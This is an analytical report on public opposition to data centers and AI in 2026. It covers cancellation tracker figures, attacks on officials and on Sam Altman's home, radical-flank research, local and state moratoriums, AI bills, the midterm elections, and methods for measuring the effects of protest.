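For the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion, while Heatmap Pro counts 20 cancelled projects worth $41.7 billion. Delays could explain the whole difference if the 75 include all 20 cancelled projects and the other 55, worth about $88 billion, were only delayed. Data Center Watch's public summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, but an earlier report did. Over two years, it found $18 billion worth of blocked projects and $46 billion worth of delayed ones, so blocked projects made up 28% of the value. Heatmap Pro's total is a similar share of Data Center Watch's, at 32%.

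Totals of "blocked or delayed" investment combine cancelled projects with delayed ones that may still be built. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began a few weeks after residents voted against it, Fortune (2026) reports. A project like that can add $16 billion to such a total.

The figures for 2026 do not form a single trend. Relae counted only cancellations, so the fall in the table from Data Center Watch's 75 and then 45 to Relae's 16 does not show that opposition collapsed. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae's count was more than twice the seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. The quarterly figures should not be added together either, because a project that residents delayed in February and stopped in August could be counted twice.

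The fall in Data Center Watch's figure from 75 to 45 is a fairer comparison because both numbers come from the same tracker. Opponents may have had less success in the spring, or developers may have stopped proposing data centers where they expected opposition, which would be a success for opponents that no tracker records.

### Did opponents cause the cancellations?

Trackers can't always tell why a project failed. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, examined Data Center Watch's first report and found that permitting or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. Several large projects listed as blocked had faced no local opposition. Their developers had withdrawn them and submitted similar plans for a nearby site.

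Other cases have more than one possible cause. Fortune (2026) describes a project in Wake County, North Carolina, that the developer withdrew after both protests and changes to zoning rules. Protesters may have brought about the zoning changes, or the developer may have left because of the rules alone. Relae's 16 cancellations are a little clearer, since local governments formally rejected seven projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, and a developer short of money or electricity may be willing to let local opposition take the blame.

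Heatmap Pro's review suggests that about 40% of data centers that face sustained opposition are cancelled. To know how many of these cancellations the opposition caused, we would need the cancellation rate for similar unopposed projects. That rate could be high. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* quotes an estimate by Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, that only about 10% of current projects will be completed. Opponents may also target weak projects, or fight hardest when they think they can win.

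Heatmap Pro counted two data center cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, but companies also proposed many more data centers each year. It argues that cancellations grew faster than the industry, since they quadrupled in a year when data centers' electricity use rose by about 22%. The number of new proposals would be a better comparison, because electricity use reflects only data centers already running. Proposals may have grown much faster than 22%.

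The share of projects that face opposition also varies between trackers. Heatmap Pro found local opponents contesting at least 99 of 770 planned data centers, or 13%, at the start of 2026. In the second quarter, Data Center Watch reported that opponents had blocked or delayed more than half of the large projects it had begun tracking. Opposition grew in between, but when a tracker's list of projects comes from news of local disputes, most of the projects on it will naturally be in dispute.

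All these organisations have something to sell. Data Center Watch charges for its detailed reports and belongs to 10a Labs, which does research for AI companies. Heatmap Pro is a paid service. Exponent sells advice to data center developers and ends its critique of Data Center Watch with a list of its services. Developers are more likely to pay for information about local opposition if that opposition looks strong, so trackers have a reason to count generously. I know of no evidence that any of them has invented a case. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), from a research service for the data center industry, counted only four cancellations by February and listed four other projects as unlikely to go ahead.

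### Attacks on homes in April 2026

On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a developer's request to rezone land for a data center. He was at home but was not injured. ACLED's May overview described the attacker as unidentified. The note makes the motive clearer than in most such cases, although only an arrest could confirm who wrote it and why.

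Four days later, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after he allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. He faces federal charges over the firebomb and state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison.

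Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that threatened Altman and discussed AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Both could be true, since someone with psychosis can still choose a target because of things he has read. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf. They suspected she might have helped him but had not proved it.

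Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which in California lets some defendants receive treatment instead of a trial. His lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

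A few days after the firebombing, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's home. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* mentions fears of copycat attacks but gives no motive for this one. The incident shouldn't count as violence against AI unless investigators find a motive related to AI.

Axios concluded that there was "no clear trend" of AI-related violence. Three incidents are too few to establish one. If attacks happened independently and at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ a month, the chance of seeing $k$ of them in a month would be

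$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

With three attacks in a month, the 95% interval for $\lambda$ runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be less than one attack a month or more than eight. Even this interval overstates the evidence for a trend, because people singled out April for having three attacks. The second person to target Altman's home may also have got the idea from the first, in which case the attacks were not independent.

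### Threats, plots and civil disobedience

In May 2026, the treasurer of Saline Township, where the $16 billion data center was under construction, resigned, citing death threats. In June, the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior government officials at a sports event at the White House. According to The Soufan Center, anger about data centers' water use was only one of many grievances behind the plot.

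Over the year to July 2026, The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts and comments that used threatening language about data centers, a small fraction of the posts against them. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings and equipment, and only a small minority were against councillors, planning officials or companies. Many other posts and comments seemed rhetorical, using violent words without naming a particular place or person. Some people disguise threats to get past moderators, so a search for threatening words will miss some serious threats and pick up many jokes.

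Some protesters break the law without trying to hurt anyone. In November, campaigners entered a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam, and police arrested more than 200 of them. All were free by the next afternoon. Using arrests to measure violence would make this protest look far worse than the Indianapolis shooting. Dutch members of Extinction Rebellion had gone further in July and attacked property, throwing balloons of chemicals at a Microsoft data center. People in American cities have also attacked property by sawing down Flock cameras.

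ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2026) covers more than a million protests and riots over about six years, of which 11.3% were riots. At that rate, 75 demonstrations against data centers would include eight or nine riots. ACLED's May overview mentions none, and the only violence over data centers it describes is the shooting. Most demonstrations against data centers therefore seem to have been peaceful, but the comparison is rough, because riots worldwide often follow elections and the 11.3% includes mob violence.

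### Attacks on robotaxis

People began attacking driverless cars before they began demonstrating against data centers. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded at least 21 incidents of people harassing or damaging Waymo's vehicles in the two years to the end of 2018. In February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo car and set it on fire. People burned at least five more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids.

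It is hard to say how much of this was opposition to AI. Some residents in Arizona said they didn't want companies testing the cars on their streets. Nobody has established a common motive for the crowd in Chinatown, and crowds sometimes burn ordinary cars too. The protesters in Los Angeles were protesting immigration enforcement. Some people distrust Waymo's cameras because police can ask for the footage. But a driverless car is also an easy target, since it stops when people stand in front of it and has no driver to defend it.

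### Warnings and responses

Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said the authorities would treat the firebombing of Altman's home as domestic terrorism, and an FBI official called it "planned, targeted and extremely serious". ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, warned of further attacks on local officials and possible sabotage of data centers.

The American government has warned about violence against technology before. In May 2020, a Department of Homeland Security intelligence report said that conspiracy theories linking 5G phone networks to COVID-19 were inciting attacks on phone masts, and that the threat would probably grow. People in Britain had set fire to dozens of masts that spring. Such warnings help companies decide what to protect, but they don't measure how many people are planning attacks.

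Campaign groups condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none with an explicit call to violence, though moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous". Stop AI had condemned its own co-founder's alleged threats five months earlier.

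After the attack, some AI executives and critics asked whether warnings of extinction were encouraging violence. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. The argument against such warnings is that someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone might think almost anything is justified to stop it. But about a third of American adults, more than 80 million people, see a high risk of extinction from AI, and almost none of them have attacked anybody, so the belief is useless for predicting who will become violent. It could still influence whom a violent or disturbed person decides to attack. The note in the Indianapolis shooting was about data centers, which suggests that people can also turn violent over AI without any talk of extinction.

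### Does a radical flank help or harm the moderates?

Experiments on other movements have found both positive and negative effects, depending on which group people were asked about.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights campaigners and opponents of abortion. Participants read about protesters who used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. They supported the movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. The researchers call this a dilemma because the same tactics are good at attracting publicity.

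In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested whether a radical group can help a moderate one. In two experiments, 2,772 participants read about two groups in the same movement, either for animal rights or for action on climate change. The description of the moderate group stayed the same throughout. When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. Radical demands did not have this effect.

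The two studies are compatible because one measured support for the group or movement that used extreme tactics, while the other measured support for a moderate group with the same cause. A firebombing could therefore make PauseAI look better compared with the attacker while making people less willing to support a pause.

Researchers have also found evidence of a positive flank effect outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, including Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This is a correlation, so something else, such as following the news more closely, could have caused both changes. The study also looked at traffic disruption,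 so its findings may not apply to attempts to kill someone.

Evidence on street violence is less encouraging for campaigners. In 2016, a riot broke out in Barcelona while pollsters were surveying people about the 15-M movement, a Spanish protest movement against austerity. Because the timing of each interview was unrelated to the riot, Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. Support for the movement was about 12 points lower after the riot.

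None of these studies was about AI, and a positive flank effect may be less likely for AI protest. Simpson and colleagues introduced participants to a radical group and a moderate one side by side, so the contrast was obvious. Most Americans have probably never heard of PauseAI, and people can't prefer a moderate group to a violent one if they don't know it exists. Moreno-Gama's presence on PauseAI's forum makes it even harder to tell the moderate side from the violent one. A researcher could test this by showing participants news reports about a fictional attack on an AI company, mentioning a peaceful group to only half of them, and asking all of them whether they support a pause.

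## Has opposition changed laws, elections and company plans?

Opponents of AI have changed local law more than state law, and state law more than federal law. Dozens of American towns and counties have paused or banned data centers, New York has paused some state permits for large ones, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Voters sided against data centers in nearly every ballot measure on them in November 2026. Candidates of both parties took up the issue, but there is little evidence that it decided many congressional races.

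### How a data center gets permission

American towns and counties control most land use through zoning codes, which divide land into districts and list what owners may build in each. If a district already allows data centers, officials generally have to approve any plan that meets the written standards, and residents can do little about it. Otherwise the developer must ask for a special permit or a rezoning, which changes the rules for that piece of land.

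A rezoning usually involves two public hearings. A planning commission hears from the developer and residents and makes a recommendation. The elected council then holds its own hearing and votes. The council may also vote on tax breaks and on a development agreement, a contract that sets terms such as noise limits and payments to the town. Many projects then need state environmental permits and a connection to the grid.

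Residents can speak at each hearing. If an Ohio council approves a rezoning, they can still force a referendum on it by collecting enough signatures within 30 days. Ruth, the imaginary Ohio bookkeeper whose council approved a data center, might still have stopped it that way. Residents can also sue. A judge is unlikely to overturn a rezoning because of how the building looks, but may do so if the council gave too little public notice.

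When a council decides on a special permit, it must apply existing rules and needs evidence that the project breaks them, so a council that refuses a permit because residents dislike AI could lose in court. A moratorium temporarily avoids this problem because it stops all applications while officials write new rules. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

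### From refusals to moratoriums

Most of the first local moratoriums followed complaints from residents. In the autumn of 2025, after residents complained about electricity bills and other issues, the Chicago suburb of Aurora stopped approving data centers for 180 days. By early 2026, more than 60 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or some other restriction, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*.

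By the summer, many councils were acting before any developer had applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Santa Fe County in New Mexico paused construction for 18 months. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighbouring town, and Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached the towns around it. Independence County, Arkansas, passed a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply. It is about twice as long as the Lake Tahoe moratorium, so a landowner might have a better chance of challenging it.

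Moratoriums can spread even if public opinion doesn't change. When one town refuses a data center, the developer may try the next town, whose council then has a reason to pass its own moratorium. The number of moratoriums is also a poor measure of how much construction they prevent. Johnson County, Iowa, passed one in 2025 although developers had shown hardly any interest in building there.

### New York's pause

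On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of more than 20 megawatts. The vote was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Supporters had sent more than 60 memos, according to New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul had been reluctant, and told reporters in May that data centers were "a local decision for municipalities".

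On 14 July she issued an executive order instead of a blanket moratorium. Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026) describes the order as the result of talks between Hochul and the legislature after the bill passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) sets out its terms:

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
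|---|---|---|
| Size covered | Over 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more |
| What it pauses | Certain permits for large data centers | Environmental permits that the state has discretion to refuse |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental study, with no deadline |
| Status | Passed by both chambers in June | In force since 14 July |

The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also does not affect local permits, so a developer who needs no discretionary permit from the state can still build. A 49-megawatt data center would fall under the bill but not the order.

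Opponents probably had some influence on Hochul's decision, because she acted after large majorities in both chambers had voted for a moratorium she didn't want. But developers had also asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of data centers to the grid, over a third of New York's record electricity demand. A governor might reasonably have ordered a study of those requests even without protests.

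### How Maine's moratorium failed

Maine came close to passing the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. The House passed the final version by 79 to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13 on 14 April.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill ten days later, though she supported a moratorium in principle. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she said she would have signed it if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a closed paper mill in Jay. The mill had once provided about 22% of the town's tax base. Town and county officials had written to her in support of the project, which the developers expected to create at least 100 permanent jobs.

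Accounts differ on how the veto survived. Kail's *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban* reports votes in both chambers, including one of 20 to 11 in the Senate. The official history reproduced in LegiScan's *ME LD307* shows only a House vote, on 29 April, of 72 to 65 for overriding the veto. An override needs two-thirds of those voting, or 92 of 137, so it failed by 20 votes and the House filed the bill as dead. If all 13 absent members had also voted to override, supporters would have had 85 votes but needed 100. A vetoed bill that began in the House goes to the Senate only if the House overrides first, so the Senate figure may belong to a different bill.

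Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that Mills was running for the US Senate and that nearly all of her party's legislators had backed the bill. Signing it would have been the safer choice with Democratic primary voters, so the veto fits her own explanation, that one community wanted its data center, better than an attempt to win those voters.

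Opponents did get a law that bars data centers from Maine's business tax incentive programmes, which Mills signed on the day of the veto. The law doesn't stop anyone from building a data center, and a governor could support it just to save money.

### Advocacy groups and California's AI law

The role of advocacy groups is easier to trace in California's law on frontier AI. Outside groups there can formally sponsor a bill, which means they help write it and find votes for it. In 2024, three groups sponsored state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, and Encode, an organisation founded by students. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue developers who caused disasters.

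OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener followed that approach in a second bill, SB 53, which Encode again co-sponsored. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

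The sponsors kept raising the subject with legislators for two years, and without them Newsom might have had no bill to sign. But they pushed hard for both bills, so their pressure doesn't explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. The bill he signed required much less of companies, and his own experts had recommended its approach. Street protest seems to have mattered little, since the sponsors mainly lobbied.

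### Frontier AI bills in Congress

No major bill on frontier AI had become federal law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

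Four weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails for AI and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had introduced their AI bill before the election, so the election can't have prompted it, but the result may affect whether a stronger bill passes. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a tougher bill early in 2027, though President Trump would have to sign it.

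Politicians have been slower to support a national halt to data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one early in 2026, but Congress has not passed it. In Heatmap's May poll, 66% of Democratic voters and 55% of Republican voters supported the idea. Limiting the effect of data centers on electricity bills has had more support in the Senate, which has passed a bill on construction permits with a provision to keep other customers from paying for data centers' power.

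### What happened in Festus

In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, replaced half of their eight-member council, removing all four members who were up for re-election. KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026) reports that a week earlier the council had approved rules for a $6 billion data center on 360 acres. The four winners all campaigned against the project and promised more openness.

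One of the losers, Brian Wehner, had voted against the project the week before the election, though he had supported earlier steps. Voters may not have known about his latest vote or may not have forgiven his earlier support. Voters were also angry about how the council had behaved. One winner, Dan Moore, mentioned records in which city officials had called the opponents "uneducated". It is therefore hard to say how much the data center itself affected the result.

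Incumbents also lost outside Festus. Voters in Independence, Missouri, removed council members who had given tax breaks to a data center, KCUR (2026) reports. In Pacific, another Missouri town with a proposed data center, the mayor lost to a member of her council. A determined group can sway local elections more easily because few people vote in them. If 2,000 people vote and the incumbent would normally win by 200, opponents need only 101 of the incumbent's supporters to switch sides.

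But removing council members hasn't stopped the Festus project. Residents petitioned to recall the mayor and three remaining councilmen, but in June the council voted 4–3 against holding the recall elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). A judge dismissed the residents' lawsuit over the recalls on 31 August (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*). In August the mayor had no plans to put a data center moratorium on the council's agenda (Carbery, *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium*).

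Opponents are now relying on a separate lawsuit against the city and the developer. Particle.news' *Festus Voters Oust Four Council Members Over $6 Billion Data Center Deal* lists their claims, which include secret talks, poor public notice and "spot zoning", which means giving one plot special treatment that doesn't fit its surroundings. The next hearing is on 10 December (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*). A new council can't simply cancel an agreement that the old one signed, so opponents would have gained more by winning the election before the council voted on the agreement.

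### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows that 13 of the 41 measures would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted the same 41 measures in ten states but wrongly described them all as restrictions.

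| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial ban | 17 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Non-binding question against data centers | 2 | Both passed |
| Review of certain developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other approval for data centers | 6 | All failed |
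| Non-binding question in favour of data centers | 7 | All failed |

People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no. This could help explain why the measures in favour of data centers failed, but not why 27 measures against them passed.

The 41 places were not typical of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, four of them in the city of Wilmington (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Many measures reach the ballot because opponents have already organised a petition. Even so, the results are roughly what one would expect from national polls. If about three-quarters of Americans oppose a data center nearby, opponents should have a majority in almost every town, despite local differences in opinion.

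Rural communities were divided. Voters in two parts of Adams County, Ohio, adopted zoning that limits where developers can build data centers, and Heatmap found rural voters almost ten percentage points more likely than others to support a moratorium. But the industry's only win was in Harwood, a small town outside Fargo, and officials in the old mill town of Jay lobbied for their data center. A town that has lost its main employer may judge the same offer differently from a farming community that hasn't.

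### Did AI decide the midterms?

Candidates behaved as if AI could lose them votes. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", but turned to restricting data centers in rural areas after his Democratic opponent attacked him over them. The Republicans still lost the governorship. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports similar retreats by politicians in both parties.

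*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure includes people who would have voted the same way anyway. For example, a lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can truthfully call them a major factor in voting for a Democrat. To change a result, AI had to make people switch parties, or vote when they would otherwise have stayed home. The figure is also far higher than the 6% who named AI in June, when they had to choose their top two issues.

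Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the elections. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI was connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

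Electricity bills make these views especially hard to separate. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* notes that candidates linked the cost of living, electricity rates and data centers in a single story. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, saw an early sign of the issue's power in the November 2025 elections, including those for the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity rates. Georgians who voted against higher bills may have had no opinion about AI.

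The size of the Democratic victory is the best reason to doubt that AI decided it. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in states as different as Kansas and Maine, which suggests a national swing with several causes. If data centers had been a main cause, the swing should have been larger where developers had proposed them than in otherwise similar places. Comparing those places would be more informative than asking voters for their reasons.

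### What campaign money achieved

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage puts their spending at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Not all of the $44.4 million came from opponents of AI. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network of political groups that shares its name with the polling firm.

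| Network | Main supporters | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | One light federal law | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, teachers' unions | Make AI money a liability | All five of its targets lost |
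| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Make AI money a liability | All six of its targets lost |

Party explains these results better than money does. Gage names 13 general-election candidates the first two networks supported. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, also reports that most of the Republicans AI groups supported lost.

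The other two networks' perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the ten people defeated were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The lists show eleven defeats because Husted was on both. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, whose defeat can't be explained by the national swing.

Headlines about the tech industry's election losses also combine AI and cryptocurrency spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent against Brown in Ohio.

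AI groups had spent much more in the primaries, where party makes no difference. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis of their spending, found that the groups changed tactics as the backlash grew. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises that analysis, Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost. It's impossible to tell from one defeat what would have happened without the spending, which came from groups on both sides, but the result looks like the industry's biggest success. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

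### How companies responded

Companies have offered money, advertising and new designs in response to the opposition. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay more for the electricity its data centers use. Such a promise could solve the problem of rising bills if the company pays the full cost of new power plants and lines, but it wouldn't help with noise or the loss of farmland. It also didn't persuade Jon Green, a county supervisor in Iowa, who told Heatmap he didn't know whether responsible data centers were economically possible.

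The industry's main trade group, the Data Center Coalition, set up a nonprofit called America Connects to run advertisements in at least eight states. The advertisements are about jobs and taxes and play down water use. Heatmap found that many seemed to be AI-generated, and that the websites behind them had no contact information. One advertisement aimed at Texans had more than 12 million views on YouTube. The coalition's chief executive, Josh Levi, said that "silence breeds mistrust", but he would not say how much the campaign had spent.

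The companies' efforts have not visibly improved public opinion. Opposition to nearby data centers kept rising in Heatmap's polls after Microsoft made its promise. It might have risen further without those efforts, but nobody has measured that. The trade group could test its advertisements by showing them in randomly chosen counties and polling people there and elsewhere. View counts don't measure persuasion, because a company can pay YouTube to show an advertisement to people who ignore it.

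There is better evidence that opposition affects where and when companies build. Peter Gardett, who runs an energy research firm, told Heatmap that several large projects in the PJM grid region look fully financed but are on hold until investors know how the region will treat very large electricity users. Hashim reports that, after the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. That is a forecast, and developers may avoid much of the effect by moving to other states. Nvidia's reported plan to put data centers in old telephone buildings, which The Information described as the company's answer to the backlash, would be another way to avoid local opposition.

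### How researchers test whether protest works

People protest most where many of their neighbours already agree with them, so a town with large protests might have changed its laws even without them. Comparing towns with and without protests therefore can't show what the protests achieved. To measure that, researchers need something that changes the size of a protest by chance.

Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rain in *Do Political Protests Matter?* On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party held rallies against taxes and government spending in hundreds of places. Fewer people came where it rained. The researchers compared counties with a similar chance of rain on that date, so whether a particular county got wet was close to random. If the rain affected later votes only by keeping people away from the rally, the effect of each extra protester is

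$$\frac{V_{\text{dry}}-V_{\text{wet}}}{P_{\text{dry}}-P_{\text{wet}}}$$

where $V$ is the average number of Republican votes at the next election and $P$ is the average number of protesters. Suppose dry counties had 1,000 protesters each and wet ones 600, and that Republicans later got 52,000 votes in the dry counties and 50,000 in the wet ones. Each extra protester then produced 2,000/400, or five, extra votes.

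The researchers found that each additional Tea Party protester added more than one Republican vote in 2010. Members of Congress from districts with good weather on the day of the protests also voted more conservatively later. The extra votes probably came from what protesters did afterwards, because counties where it didn't rain that day had stronger local Tea Party groups in the following months.

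The method fails if rain affects votes other than through the rallies. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon found nearly 200 things that other studies had linked to the weather, any of which could also affect votes. Many of them seem unlikely to matter when the rain fell on a single day more than a year before the election. A more practical problem is that neighbouring counties get the same weather, so hundreds of rallies provide far fewer independent tests.

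Studies without such a natural experiment are less convincing. Daniel Gillion compared votes in Congress on civil rights with protests by racial minorities in each member's district, and found that members from districts with more protest were more supportive of civil rights. He adjusted for other differences between districts, but only for those he could measure. A district could have both more protests and a more sympathetic representative because attitudes there were already changing.

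No study of this kind seems to exist for protests against AI. The 142 data center protests on 18 July 2026 would suit the Tea Party method best because they all took place on one day, but they were probably too small. If a typical crowd had a few dozen people, rain would have kept only a handful away, too few to have a detectable effect on an election. The ballot measures won't help much either, because a researcher would want to compare towns that narrowly passed a ban with towns that narrowly rejected one, and almost all the towns voted the same way.

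### Other possible causes

Higher electricity prices could lead politicians to restrict data centers even if nobody protested. Heatmap notes that areas with rising bills are more likely to pass restrictions. Researchers could compare places with the same price rises to see whether those with an organised opposition group were more likely to pass restrictions. If they were not, the bills alone would probably explain the restrictions.

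Public opposition can also change policy without protests, when politicians respond to it for electoral reasons. Abbott ordered a pause on connecting data centers to the Texas grid during a difficult election campaign. His opponent's attacks may have influenced him more than any protest, but she presumably attacked him on this issue because she knew data centers were unpopular.

Dramatic events can also change policy. Heatmap reports that the White House favoured light regulation until about the start of June 2026, when it abruptly sought early access to new AI models. Protesters had not made early access a priority, so the models' capabilities are a more likely reason for the change than protest.

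Financing is the hardest cause of cancellation to separate from opposition. An investor who leaves a project for fear of a moratorium is responding to opponents, even if no one has ever protested at the site, but the cancellation may look the same as one caused by a shortage of money.
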